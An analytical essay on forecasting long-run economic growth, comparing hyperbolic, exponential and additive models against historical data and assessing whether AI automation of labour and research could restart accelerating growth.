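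The crisis date of 2064 also depends on the assumption that a global catastrophe suddenly reduces the number of people the Earth can support to 2 billion. The new equation contributes little to this result. In an ordinary logistic model with a ceiling of 2 billion, a population of 8 billion shrinks at three times the rate at which it would grow without a ceiling. If that growth rate is 1% a year, the population halves in about 40 years. With a ceiling of 10 billion, it would keep growing.

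After the paper appeared in a journal in May 2026, Zaccone told Gizmodo (*The Global Population Could Crash by 2064, New Model Suggests*) that the crisis scenario was not a forecast. He told Spalding (*Seen Reports That The Global Population Is Set To Halve By 2064?*) that it was a "stress test" and that different historical periods need different values of K. A stress test is a reasonable use of the model, though the word "predicted" in the preprint's title could lead readers to take the scenario as a forecast.

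### The singularity as a turning point

Johansen and Sornette accept that growth can't become infinite, but still think the date at which the curve reaches infinity is meaningful. They compare the world with a coin spinning down on a table. The equations for an ideal coin reach an infinite rate of rotation in finite time. A real coin speeds up until friction stops it abruptly, so the singularity is a correct sign that the motion is about to end. Johansen and Sornette expect the present era of growth to end in a similar way, and argue that new inventions can't prevent this because inventions drive the acceleration.

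Korotayev interprets a singularity in the late 2020s as roughly when global development starts to slow. He rejects Kurzweil's expectation of vastly faster technological progress and points to population, whose growth began slowing a few decades before the predicted date. Golosovsky places the transition earlier, between 1960 and 1970, because the growth rates of population and of output above subsistence both peaked then.

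These interpretations account for the slowdown, but they make the original forecast very hard to refute. A boom, a crash or a gentle slowdown could each count as the new regime, and the change may begin 80 years before the stated date. The fitted curves don't show which of these outcomes is more likely. Korotayev and Kurzweil draw opposite forecasts from the same list of events.

Growth has to leave the hyperbola before the singularity date, when the curve becomes infinite. That date can be far too late to be a useful limit, as with Nielsen's first two hyperbolas.

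### The case for simple curves

Yakovenko defends simple fits as a way of compressing information. Kepler, for example, reduced long tables of planetary positions to a few numbers describing ellipses without knowing why planets move that way. Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity. Yakovenko aims to capture the main features of population growth and deliberately ignores small deviations.

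Johansen and Sornette give a related argument for studying world totals, using an analogy with materials under stress. Engineers predicting when a material will break learn more from the combined sound of all its tiny cracks than from a detailed study of each one. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues report that demographers' detailed projections for 2100 range from 4 to 15 billion people, and they attribute part of this spread to subjective judgements about how much each factor matters.

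This defence has some merit, because a curve with three parameters is harder to overfit than one with seven. A simple curve can also point to a real feedback. A hyperbola through the population figures for 1930 and 1960 comes strikingly close to the estimated population in 1700. Between 1700 and 1960, the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population, which an exponential cannot reproduce because its growth rate is constant.

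Astronomers could test Kepler's ellipses on every later orbit, but population curves lack that advantage. The 1960 population hyperbola failed its first long test, because growth then slowed. Like Kepler's ellipses, though, it prompted a search for causes. Kremer's theory explains both the acceleration and the slowdown, which forecasters could not have predicted from the curve alone.

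## How well have steady exponential trends predicted later growth?

The main alternative to an accelerating curve is a constant growth rate, and its best-known success is the United States. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Charles Jones (1995) imagined an economist in 1929 with accurate figures for US income per person since 1880. The economist fits a straight line to the logarithm of income, which assumes exponential growth, and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5% too high, even though those 58 years included the Great Depression and the Second World War. Income per person grew by an average of 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% a year afterwards.

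An accelerating curve would have done much worse. A hyperbola with B = 0.55, Roodman's estimate for world output, reaches infinity around 2005 if its growth rate is set to 1.81% in the middle of the period from 1880 to 1929. If it starts from actual income in 1929, it is about five times too high by 1987. The comparison is a little unfair to Roodman, who estimated B from total world output over 12,000 years, not from income per person in one rich country. But any further acceleration in GWP now has to come mainly from output per person, so the steady growth of output per person in a leading economy is relevant.

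Jones was arguing against theories in which a permanent increase in research permanently raises the growth rate. The number of scientists and engineers had grown rapidly, yet US economic growth had not sped up. At least for industrial economies, this also counts against the simplest version of Kremer's argument, in which growth is proportional to the number of potential inventors.

The evidence for a constant growth rate is less precise than a 5% prediction error suggests. Annual growth fluctuates so much that Jones's 95% confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–87 runs from −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points, so the underlying rate could have doubled without his test detecting it.

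### A favourable case

The United States was at or near the technological frontier for most of this period, and neither world war destroyed its factories. Jones also chose the country knowing how its history had turned out. The end date helped too, because the Depression would have made a forecast for 1933 far too high, and the wartime boom would have made one for 1944 too low.

Errors are larger in shorter tests. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) reports average growth in income per person for four periods of about 30 years each since 1901. The table shows the error at the end of each period for a forecast that extended the previous period's growth rate.

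| | Forecast for 1960 | Forecast for 1990 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% too low | 8% too low | 30% too high |
| OECD (mostly rich countries) | 21% too low | 23% too low | 49% too high |
| Other countries | 11% too low | 8% too low | 21% too low |
| All countries | 16% too low | 6% too low | 5% too high |

US growth rose from 1.4% a year in 1901–30 to 2.5% in 1961–90, then fell to 1.5%. Jones's forecast did so well partly because the slump, boom and slowdown it covered largely cancelled out. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) describes the constant trend as only an approximation.

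The average for all countries was easier to predict in the last two periods. In the final period, growth slowed in rich countries and sped up in poorer ones, so the average changed little. The figures before 1950 are weaker evidence because they cover fewer than half of the 113 countries.

In each of the 14 other rich countries that Jones examined, average growth was higher in 1950–87 than in 1900–29. The difference was statistically significant in six of them, five of which had suffered badly in the Second World War. Japan's growth rose by 4 percentage points. Even a forecaster who started from Japan's actual 1950 income and applied its pre-1930 growth rate would have predicted less than a quarter of its actual 1987 income. For the United Kingdom, the same method would have predicted a little over half.

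The faster growth did not last either. Between 1950 and 1988, growth rates tended to fall in 11 of the 14 countries, and Japan's fell by about 0.18 percentage points a year. Jones suggests that the war had left capital scarce and new investment unusually productive, and that this effect faded as countries rebuilt.

Developing countries are harder still to predict. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) criticised forecasters who assumed that China and India would keep growing at their recent pace. Abnormally fast growth has rarely lasted. Countries that grow unusually fast in one decade tend to be much closer to the world average in the next, a pattern called regression to the mean. Pritchett and Summers also find that in most developing countries, growth varies more over time than average growth varies between countries.

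Suppose a country grows by 7% a year while the world average is 2%, and that 30% of such a gap typically persists into the next decade. The best forecast is then 3.5%. Over 20 years, that would roughly double income, whereas growth of 7% would almost quadruple it.

Growth also tends to fall suddenly, so forecasts that assume a smooth return to the average understate the risk of a sharp slowdown. Pritchett and Summers advised planners to consider a much wider range of outcomes, though they did not claim that such a slowdown was inevitable in China.

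Extending each country's own trend for a century can give implausible results. When Müller and colleagues forecast countries separately, their median forecast was that South Korea would be more than six times as rich per person as the United States in 100 years. A good forecast for a fast-growing country therefore needs information from other countries as well as from that country's own past.

### Does productivity grow in a straight line?

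An exponential trend can also fail because growth slows gradually. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that this is normal for total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain. Economists usually calculate it from

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is hours worked, and A is TFP. The exponent α is about 0.3. If output rises by 3% while capital and hours stay the same, TFP has risen by 3%. New technology can raise it, but so can better education or management.

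Philippon proposes that total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage as standard theory assumes. He finds that US TFP, set to 1 in 1947, has risen by about 0.0245 a year. This was a growth rate of 2.45% at first, but about half that once TFP had doubled, some 40 years later.

He fitted both models to 1947–83 and used them to predict productivity in 1984–2019. They fitted the earlier period about equally well, but the straight line then stayed close to actual productivity, while the exponential rose well above it. The gap can be estimated from a line that starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by 0.0245 a year, reaching 1.88 in 1983 and 2.76 in 2019. An exponential through the same 1947 and 1983 values reaches 3.54 in 2019, which is 28% higher.

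Philippon also made a new forecast every year from a slowly updated estimate of the trend. For US data since 1890, the exponential model's typical error was 24% larger than the additive model's when forecasting 10 years ahead and 44% larger when forecasting 20 years ahead. The additive model had smaller errors in all 23 countries he tested. NSW Treasury's *Trends in productivity* (2023) reports that exponential growth with a one-off change in its rate also predicted productivity less accurately than additive growth.

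When TFP grows additively, income per person still rises by larger amounts each year, because more productive economies also accumulate more capital, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Philippon estimated how much US output would rise between 2020 and 2060 if population stayed constant. The exponential model gives a doubling, with a range from 1.6 to 2.6 times the 2020 level. The additive model gives 1.59 times, with a range from 1.42 to 1.76.

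### Objections to the straight line

One objection, made in The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, is that the post-war record is too short to distinguish linear from exponential growth. A rough calculation supports this. A straight line and an exponential that agree in 1947 and 2019 differ by only about 12% halfway between. US productivity growth has varied by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year since the war. If the effects of those fluctuations last, they would typically push productivity about 6% away from its path by the midpoint, which is about half the gap between the two models.

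Comparisons between the models also depend on how they treat volatility. *Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, first found the US data since 1954 to be about 50 times as probable under additive growth as under exponential growth. But percentage growth had become steadier over the period, and the additive model captures this automatically because equal-sized shocks become smaller in percentage terms as productivity rises. When both models allowed for changing volatility, the ratio fell to 1.56. Someone who had thought the models equally likely would then give additive growth a probability of 61%.

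The post's author also fitted both models to British data going back to the thirteenth century, with changes of trend at the dates Philippon identified. This time the calculated ratio favoured exponential growth by 3,742 to 1, though the author warned that a programming error or a poor fit was more likely than evidence that strong. The British productivity figures are also rough, because Philippon derived them from income per person.

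A newer test partly answers the objection about volatility. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared exponential and additive models of growth using US productivity data from 1890 to 2022. At each date, they estimated the current trend from earlier figures only, forecast productivity ten years ahead, and scored each model by the probability it had given to the actual result. They started with a 90% probability that growth was exponential. That probability barely changed until about the 1970s, but by 2022 the probability of additive growth was close to 100%. The result was the same when they let volatility change up to three times.

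That near-certainty is probably too strong. A new forecast is made every year for the next ten years, so the forecasts overlap and one unusual year can affect up to ten of them. Jones and colleagues scale their evidence down to a quarter, but the overlap could justify a larger reduction.

Their comparison of forecast errors is easier to interpret. Over ten years, the additive model's average squared error for the United States was less than half the exponential model's. The additive model also had smaller errors in 22 of 23 countries. (The text names Ireland as the exception, but the table shows Greece.) The evidence for China was ambiguous because its productivity stagnated until about 1980 and then rose quickly. A later version of the paper by Jones and colleagues limits the main claim to the United States and calls growth there "conditionally additive".

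The additive model also fails when the yearly gain changes. Measured in units of its 1890 level, US productivity rose by about 0.02 a year before the 1930s and by about 0.07 a year by 1950, so both models' forecasts for the 1950s were too low. In British data, Philippon finds earlier increases in the yearly gain in the late seventeenth century and around 1830. He attributes most of the long-run acceleration to these rare breaks, and a straight line fitted between two breaks does not predict the next one. His account resembles the view that growth comes in jumps, except that percentage growth slows between them.

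### Ranges for the next century

Climate economists need income forecasts over 50 to 100 years, because the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide depends on how rich people will be when it occurs. A single trend is of little use for this, so researchers estimate a range.

Müller, Stock and Watson split the logarithm of each country's income per person into two parts:

y = f + c

The first part, f, is a global trend based on the average for rich countries. The second, c, is the country's distance from that trend. For a typical country, this distance tends to shrink by half in about 230 years. The growth rate of f can drift for decades, but it tends to return to an estimated long-run average of about 1.9% a year.

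The model has more than 800 parameters. To estimate them, Müller and colleagues removed fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, which left roughly 17 numbers for a country with 118 years of data. They then simulated many possible futures, allowing for random changes in growth and uncertainty about the parameters.

| Average growth in income per person | Median | 67% interval |
|---|---|---|
| World, next 50 years | 2.05% | 1.0–3.0% |
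| World, next 100 years | 2.04% | 1.1–3.0% |
| United States, next 50 years | not stated here | 0.6–2.7% |
| United States, next 100 years | not stated here | 0.7–2.6% |

The US median is close to the global median, about 1.9% a year. Over a century, the interval for world income runs from roughly a threefold to a nineteenfold rise. The intervals for average growth are slightly narrower over 100 years than over 50 because good and bad decades have more time to offset each other, but the range for the level of income still widens.

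The interval's width depends partly on a judgement about how much the global growth rate drifts, because 118 years of data contain very little information about such slow changes. The 100-year interval for the world widened to 0.7–3.1% when Müller and colleagues assumed 50% more drift, and narrowed to 1.5–2.9% when they assumed half the original amount.

They also tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997 and forecasting the following 20 to 40 years. If the ranges were right, about a quarter of countries should have ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted range, measured relative to the global trend. For the 20-year forecasts from 1977, 57% did, so the forecasts were too high for many countries. The later forecasts were much better. Global growth was below the predicted median in all six tests, but the periods overlap, so this is weak evidence of a bias. Nobody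 can yet test the 100-year ranges.

*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared a survey of experts with a similar statistical method. Its median forecast is for world income per person to grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the 67% interval is about 1.0–3.2%, very close to the one from Müller and colleagues. The two studies are not fully independent, because both use twentieth-century data and related statistical methods.

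Neither range allows for much acceleration beyond modern experience. In the model by Müller and colleagues, growth can be high for decades by chance, but a larger economy doesn't grow faster, and the growth rate tends to return to its average. If their projections for the world followed a normal distribution with the same interval, average growth of 10% a year would be about eight standard deviations above the median, though their actual distribution has somewhat fatter tails. An appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon*, which uses these projections for up to 300 years, calls the tails quite wide and explains how the paper truncates them. Even so, the width comes from uncertainty about ordinary growth, not from a mechanism that could cause explosive growth.

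Experts can consider events that have no precedent in the data, but their forecasts have usually stayed near past growth rates. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, the median forecast for US output growth was 2.5% a year. It rose to only about 4% in a scenario where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

### A larger sample from technology

Researchers can test forecasting methods on dozens of technologies, but the world economy has only one history. They test the methods by hindcasting, an out-of-sample test in which they forecast what came after a past date using only the data available at that date.

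Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast the costs of 62 technologies with six rules. Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of total production to date, performed best. A generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, was almost as good. The two rules give similar forecasts when production grows exponentially, as it did for most of these technologies.

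Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used 53 technologies to study how errors grow with the forecast horizon. In their model, costs fall at a constant average rate but receive a random shock every year, and the effects of the shocks last. In the simplest version, the variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is

σ²·(h + h²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, h is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from having misjudged the trend, an error that builds up every year. The two are equal when the forecast extends as far into the future as the data extend into the past. Beyond that point, error in the estimated trend dominates.

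If yearly shocks are about 15% and the forecaster has 20 years of data, the typical error is a factor of 1.8 after 10 years and 5 after 40. Farmer and Lafond also allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated, which makes long-range errors larger. After they adjusted for volatility and horizon, errors for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore pool past errors from many technologies to judge how wrong a new forecast is likely to be, which is impossible with a single series for the whole world.

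Jones's standard errors imply that US growth fluctuated by about 4 percentage points from year to year. With fluctuations that large, 49 years of data and a 58-year forecast, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of about 1.6, but Jones's forecast missed by only 5%. Either the forecast was lucky or the US economy tends to return to its earlier path after a shock, as it eventually did after the Depression.

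These results support exponential forecasts with wide margins of error, but mainly for technologies that people kept making and measuring, since abandoned products leave short records or none. A steady fall in the cost of one product also doesn't imply steady growth in the whole economy, because a product can become a smaller share of spending as it gets cheaper.

### Damping the trend

Forecasting competitions provide an even larger sample. Organisers withhold the latest part of many series, ask competitors to predict it, and compare the errors. One common method estimates a series' current level and trend and extends the trend unchanged. In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985), Gardner and McKenzie proposed a version in which the trend fades. If b is the current yearly change, the predicted change h years ahead is

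b·φ^h

with φ slightly below 1. At φ = 0.9, growth of 2% a year falls to 0.7% after ten years. At φ = 1, there is no damping.

Damped trends, which flatten over time, have tended to beat undamped ones in forecasting competitions, including the M3 competition, for which Makridakis and Hibon (2000) used 3,003 economic, business and demographic series. Damping helps because a recent trend is partly luck, and even a real trend may weaken. Country growth rates regress to the mean for much the same reason. An accelerating curve does the opposite of damping by projecting that growth will speed up.

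We cannot tell from the competition results what will happen to world output over a century, partly because M3's forecasts for yearly series extended only six years. Damping growth all the way to zero would also be strange for world income, which has grown for two centuries. Damping it towards a long-run average is more plausible, and Müller and colleagues do something similar. A method that works best across thousands of series can still fail badly on the rare one that is about to speed up.

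### How far ahead extrapolation has worked

Steady exponential trends have worked best for income per person in large, rich economies that avoided wartime destruction, and for averages across many countries. Extending the previous growth rate over about 30 years has typically produced errors of 5% to 30% for these series, though the error for the OECD reached 49% by 2017. In a single fast-growing country, even the next decade's growth is hard to predict from the last decade's. For productivity over 10 to 20 years, assuming a constant yearly gain has been more accurate than assuming a constant percentage increase, but it has been less reliable across periods when the size of the gain changed.

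The technology formula gives reason for particular caution when a forecast extends further into the future than the data used to estimate the trend extend into the past. Modern growth data cover one to two centuries, so a forecast for 2050 is within this limit. But more years of data help only if the same process continues, and the largest errors have come from changes in the process.

In Roodman's series, gross world product grew by just under 0.2% a year from 1500 to 1700. Extending that rate would have given a forecast about 30% too low for 1820 and too low by a factor of almost 100 for 2019. Roodman's accelerating model also underestimated output in 1820, but it has overestimated output since 1990. Constant growth predicted population since 1960 better than accelerating growth did. Steady trends have therefore predicted growth fairly well within the industrial era, but they would not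 have predicted the faster growth that came with it.

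## Did acceleration end in the 1960s, and could AI restart it?

World output grew faster in the 1960s than in any other decade on record. Forecasts that assume steady growth have been fairly accurate since then, partly because growth has not accelerated. Curves that project the long acceleration forward have no basis if it has ended for good. If it was only interrupted, a new technology might restart it, and most people who expect this think that technology will be AI.

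### Growth since 1950

The table gives average annual growth. Output figures up to 2019 come from Roodman's series, and the output figure in the last row comes from World Bank data. The population figures are United Nations estimates. Growth in income per person is roughly output growth minus population growth.

| Period | Output | Population | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 4.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
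| 1960–70 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 1970–80 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980–90 | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 2000–10 | 3.9% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 2010–19 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 2019–25 | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.9% |

Growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s, but it has remained far faster than in any century before the twentieth. Output growth fell by 1.4 percentage points between the 1960s and the 2010s, and slower population growth accounts for 0.8 points of that decline. Growth in income per person more than halved by the 1980s, then mostly recovered as China and other poor countries caught up with richer ones. Income per person grew by an average of about 1.9% a year over the 55 years from 1960, according to Conversable Economist (2017).

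Recent official figures show no new acceleration. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). In January, the World Bank (2026) forecast 2.6% for 2026 and 2.7% for 2027. The World Bank's figures are lower largely because it converts output at market exchange rates, whereas the IMF adjusts for local prices, which gives more weight to fast-growing economies such as India and China.

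Fortune (2026) reported that by June, the World Bank considered the 2020s on track to be the weakest decade since the 1960s. A pandemic, trade disputes and an oil shock contributed, so one weak decade is poor evidence about the long-run trend. The IMF thinks the AI boom is already offsetting some of the damage from expensive oil and gas.

### How the feedback broke

The blogger Scott Alexander popularised an explanation for the break, in which Kremer's loop from output to people to ideas stopped working when richer families began to have fewer children. On this account, output kept growing, but the extra went to machines and comfort and no longer produced more inventors. Machines such as tractors could do the work of many farmhands, but they couldn't come up with new inventions.

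Alexander's evidence was a graph of the time output took to double against the number of years before 2020. Doubling times fell for millennia and then stopped falling around 1960. One reader objected that choosing 2020 helped create the break, because a straight line could pass close to the recent points if the graph counted back from 2050 or 2100 instead. But the same break appears in a graph of doubling time against the size of the economy, which needs no end date.

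The fall in births can't be the whole explanation. In Kremer's simplest equation, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. World population has risen from 3.0 billion in 1960 to 8.2 billion, so technology should be improving 2.7 times as fast as it was then, even though population growth has slowed. Growth in income per person has not risen, so something must have offset the effect of the additional people.

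Falling research productivity is the leading candidate explanation for the end of acceleration. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Doubling the density of computer chips every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu infer from Bloom's results for the whole US economy that each 1% increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32%. At that rate, research effort has to double about every 22 years to keep productivity growing by 1% a year.

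Rich countries have managed this so far through more schooling and more research jobs, both of which have limits. The outlook is worse if population shrinks, as Charles Jones showed in a 2022 paper. Suppose technology improves by 1% a year today and ideas get harder to find at the rate he reports for the United States (a β of 3 in his equation). With a constant number of researchers, progress slows to 0.25% a year after a century but never stops. If the number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year, technology approaches a ceiling of 1.9 times its present level.

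On this account, steady growth is itself temporary unless something replaces the missing researchers.

### Sixty years or three doublings

Whether the slowdown since the 1960s looks like a blip or a turning point depends partly on whether one measures the period by its length or by how much output grew. The 59 years from 1960 to 2019 are 0.5% of the time since 10,000 BCE. But output grew almost ninefold in those years, which is 3.1 of the 15.5 doublings in Roodman's series, or about a fifth.

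A forecaster who believes in hyperbolic growth has to count in doublings of the economy, because in that theory the growth rate depends on the economy's size. At B = 0.55, the growth rate should have more than tripled over those three doublings, but it fell by more than a quarter. Counting in years makes this failure look small, but it would also make the acceleration of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the best evidence for hyperbolic growth, look smaller.

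Counting in doublings also overstates the evidence. If a worldwide fall in births caused most of the slowdown, the three doublings reflect a single event and shouldn't count as three separate tests. The data contain only one demographic transition, so they can't show how often acceleration resumes after such a transition.

Earlier slowdowns provide some evidence about whether acceleration could resume. Roodman notes that each ended with a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. But this was bound to be true of any slowdown that a historian can look back on from a faster-growing world, and most lasted for centuries without output even doubling.

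De Long's series contains one earlier stretch of little acceleration that is comparable to the period since the 1960s, measured in doublings of output. Output doubled three times between 4000 and 1000 BCE, growing by about 0.07% a year, and another two and a half times by 1000 CE, growing by about 0.09% a year. On a hyperbola with B = 0.55, the growth rate should have nearly tripled from the first period to the second. It rose by only about a fifth, yet the Industrial Revolution followed several centuries later. If these figures are roughly right, a long failure to accelerate doesn't rule out a later acceleration. However, the same figures also support the view that growth comes in jumps, and errors in the ancient population estimates could easily have produced the pattern.

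The historical record therefore leaves the question open. A forecaster also has to ask whether anything could replace population growth as a driver of acceleration.

### Machines that multiply with output

If AI can do research, it could restore the link from output to new ideas. A country can't quickly turn extra income into more scientists, since people take decades to raise and train, but it can buy more computers within months and could use them to run programs that make discoveries.

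Erdil and Besiroglu, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, set out a simple model of this:

Y = A·K^b

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ / A^φ

Y is output, A is technology, and K is the stock of everything that investment can increase, including AI workers if they can replace people. I is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates towards infinity if

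λ/φ + b > 1

To see why, suppose output rises by 1% and people reinvest a fixed share of it. The inputs in K eventually rise by 1% too, which adds b% to output. Research effort also rises by 1%, which eventually adds λ/φ% to technology and therefore to output. If the two effects add up to more than 1%, each round of reinvestment produces a larger gain than the one before. If they add up to less, the gains shrink with each round, and sustained growth requires an outside source, such as a growing population.

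Bloom and colleagues' figure for λ/φ is 0.32. The table combines it with the shares of land and capital used earlier to compare five economies.

| Economy | b | Effect through ideas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, land's share 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Farming, land's share 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.22 |
| Industrial, human researchers | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Industrial, AI does all research | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
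| AI does all work | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 |

In the farming economies, population grew with output, so both effects operated. In the industrial economy, extra output adds capital but no people. Because people also do the research, the effect through ideas disappears, which breaks the feedback. If AI replaces people in every kind of work, the total rises above 1 again as long as b exceeds 0.68.

The 0.32 figure is an estimate for modern American research, so the farming rows are only illustrative. The last row also depends on AI doing nearly all work. On Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that fully automating research alone would be enough for explosive growth. The table suggests this is true only if λ/φ is at least 0.7, more than twice the estimate for the whole US economy. Returns could be higher in some fields, such as software, but growth in one field has to spread to the rest of the economy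 before it shows up in GWP.

Growth could also become very fast without any new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which GWP is at least 30% above its previous peak. In their second model, technology stays fixed and the economy invests in both machines and AI workers. If an AI as productive as an average worker costs about $15,000 to build, growth exceeds 30% a year once the economy saves 20% of its income. They derived that cost from 2023 hardware prices and a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If the brain actually performs ten times as many, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. But hardware costs have been halving about every two and a half years, and if that continued, they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years, enough to offset the difference.

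This second route leads to fast exponential growth without a singularity. Hanson had reached a similar result in 2001 with a model in which machine intelligence raised growth from 4.3% a year to roughly 40%, the rate at which computing capacity was improving.

More AI workers might not mean more output per human. If the human population doubles, total consumption can double without anyone becoming richer. AI workers, by contrast, add to GWP only by producing more for the existing humans, which may be harder to keep doing without better products. Erdil and Besiroglu concede part of this point but reply that raising everyone in a typical country to the living standards of its richest residents would multiply output many times over and need no new technology.

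### What growth history adds to the argument

Davidson's forecasts for AI, like those of Erdil and Besiroglu, are based on a mechanism, the replacement of human labour by something that investment can multiply, rather than on extending a curve. All three use history to check the theory behind that mechanism. Davidson's account of the past is close to Alexander's. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively estimated a 30% probability of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

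Erdil and Besiroglu list three historical facts that their preferred theory explains. Growth accelerated while population depended on output, it stopped accelerating when population growth slowed, and long-run growth has rarely exceeded about 3% a year, which is close to the fastest that populations grow. The theory fits these facts, but economists already knew all three when they developed it. The third also fits only loosely, since rising income per person accounted for most output growth in the 2010s. Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to theories that treat institutions such as property rights as the deeper cause of growth. If those theories are right, adding workers of any kind might achieve less.

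They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warn against confidence in this figure because it relies on economic models that nobody has tested under such conditions.

The clearest lesson from history is that growth has accelerated before, so no one can assume it must stay at 2% or 3%. Karnofsky uses this to answer critics who demand exceptional evidence for any forecast that breaks with constant growth. He adds that if better data showed no smooth acceleration in the past, the theoretical case for explosive growth would remain but be somewhat weaker.

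The 12,000-year growth record can't show that AI will restart acceleration, because it contains no period in which machines did research on their own. It is also little help in predicting when a restart would lead to explosive growth. If the feedback broke in the 1960s, Roodman's median of 2047 has no basis, even if AI later restores the feedback. Suppose the feedback restarted in 2035 with the world growing at 3% a year and B at 0.55. Output would then reach infinity around 2096. An AI economy might reach that point much sooner, because factories can build computers faster than parents can raise children, but that conclusion comes from engineering rather than the growth data.

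### Weak links

Economists who doubt that growth will explode usually point to tasks that are hard to automate. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this argument in a paper that treats AI as the latest stage of automation, which has been under way in industrial economies for two centuries without any lasting rise in growth. As machines take over a task, its products get cheaper and make up a smaller share of spending, while the remaining tasks make up a larger share. Growth then depends on the essential tasks where progress is slowest. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) call these tasks "weak links".

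Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for the limit. Suppose people still do a share f of all tasks and AI does unlimited amounts of the rest. Output can then rise by at most a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is below zero when tasks depend on one another, and lower values mean tighter bottlenecks.

| Tasks left to people | Maximum rise if ρ = −1 | Maximum rise if ρ = −2 |
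|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.04 times | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 32 times |
| 1% | 10,000 times | 1,000 times |

Perfectly automating a few tasks achieves little, but automating nine-tenths of all tasks could transform the economy. The rise is finite in every row, so a singularity requires automating the last tasks too. The growth rate depends on how fast automation happens. A hundredfold rise means average growth of 58% a year if it takes a decade, but only 4.7% if it takes a century.

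The right value of ρ is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu base their range, −1.2 to −0.14, on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, which may differ from how easily one task replaces another. The supply of AI work would also be limited. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. If AI multiplied the effort on every task by only ten, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with full automation.

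The same limit applies to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of AI progress. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, and greater efficiency lets the same computers do more research. If only capability improves, there are too few automated researchers. Efficiency gains add more, acting as "population growth for AI labor", but research is still limited by the tasks that only people can do. If nine-tenths of tasks are automated and ρ is −1, unlimited computing power increases research capacity at most 100-fold.

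AI companies may be the first place where this feedback operates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and forecasts that AI will automate most AI research and development within a few years. It describes the preliminary evidence as consistent with years of progress happening in months, but notes that much remains uncertain. This forecast is about the abilities of AI systems, and world output would still depend on how quickly other industries could use them.

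Rapid AI progress need not be hyperbolic either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the basic hyperbolic equation to technology, with r in place of 1 + B, so only r above 1 leads to a singularity. Growth is quadratic at r = ½ and linear at r = 0. The paper argues that a common way of modelling self-improving AI confuses two very different kinds of explosive growth, and that a singularity looks somewhat less likely once they are separated.

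### Adoption, resources and regulation

Businesses can take years to make use of a technology that already works. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, up from 31% a year earlier, but only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. These figures are high for such a new technology, but they don't measure how much of people's work AI does.

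Delays have a limited effect on explosive growth in models where AI does everything. When Erdil and Besiroglu spread the effect of each investment over several years, the predicted growth rate fell only slightly. Slow adoption matters more for the one-time gain from partial automation, because spreading that gain over many decades keeps growth at ordinary rates.

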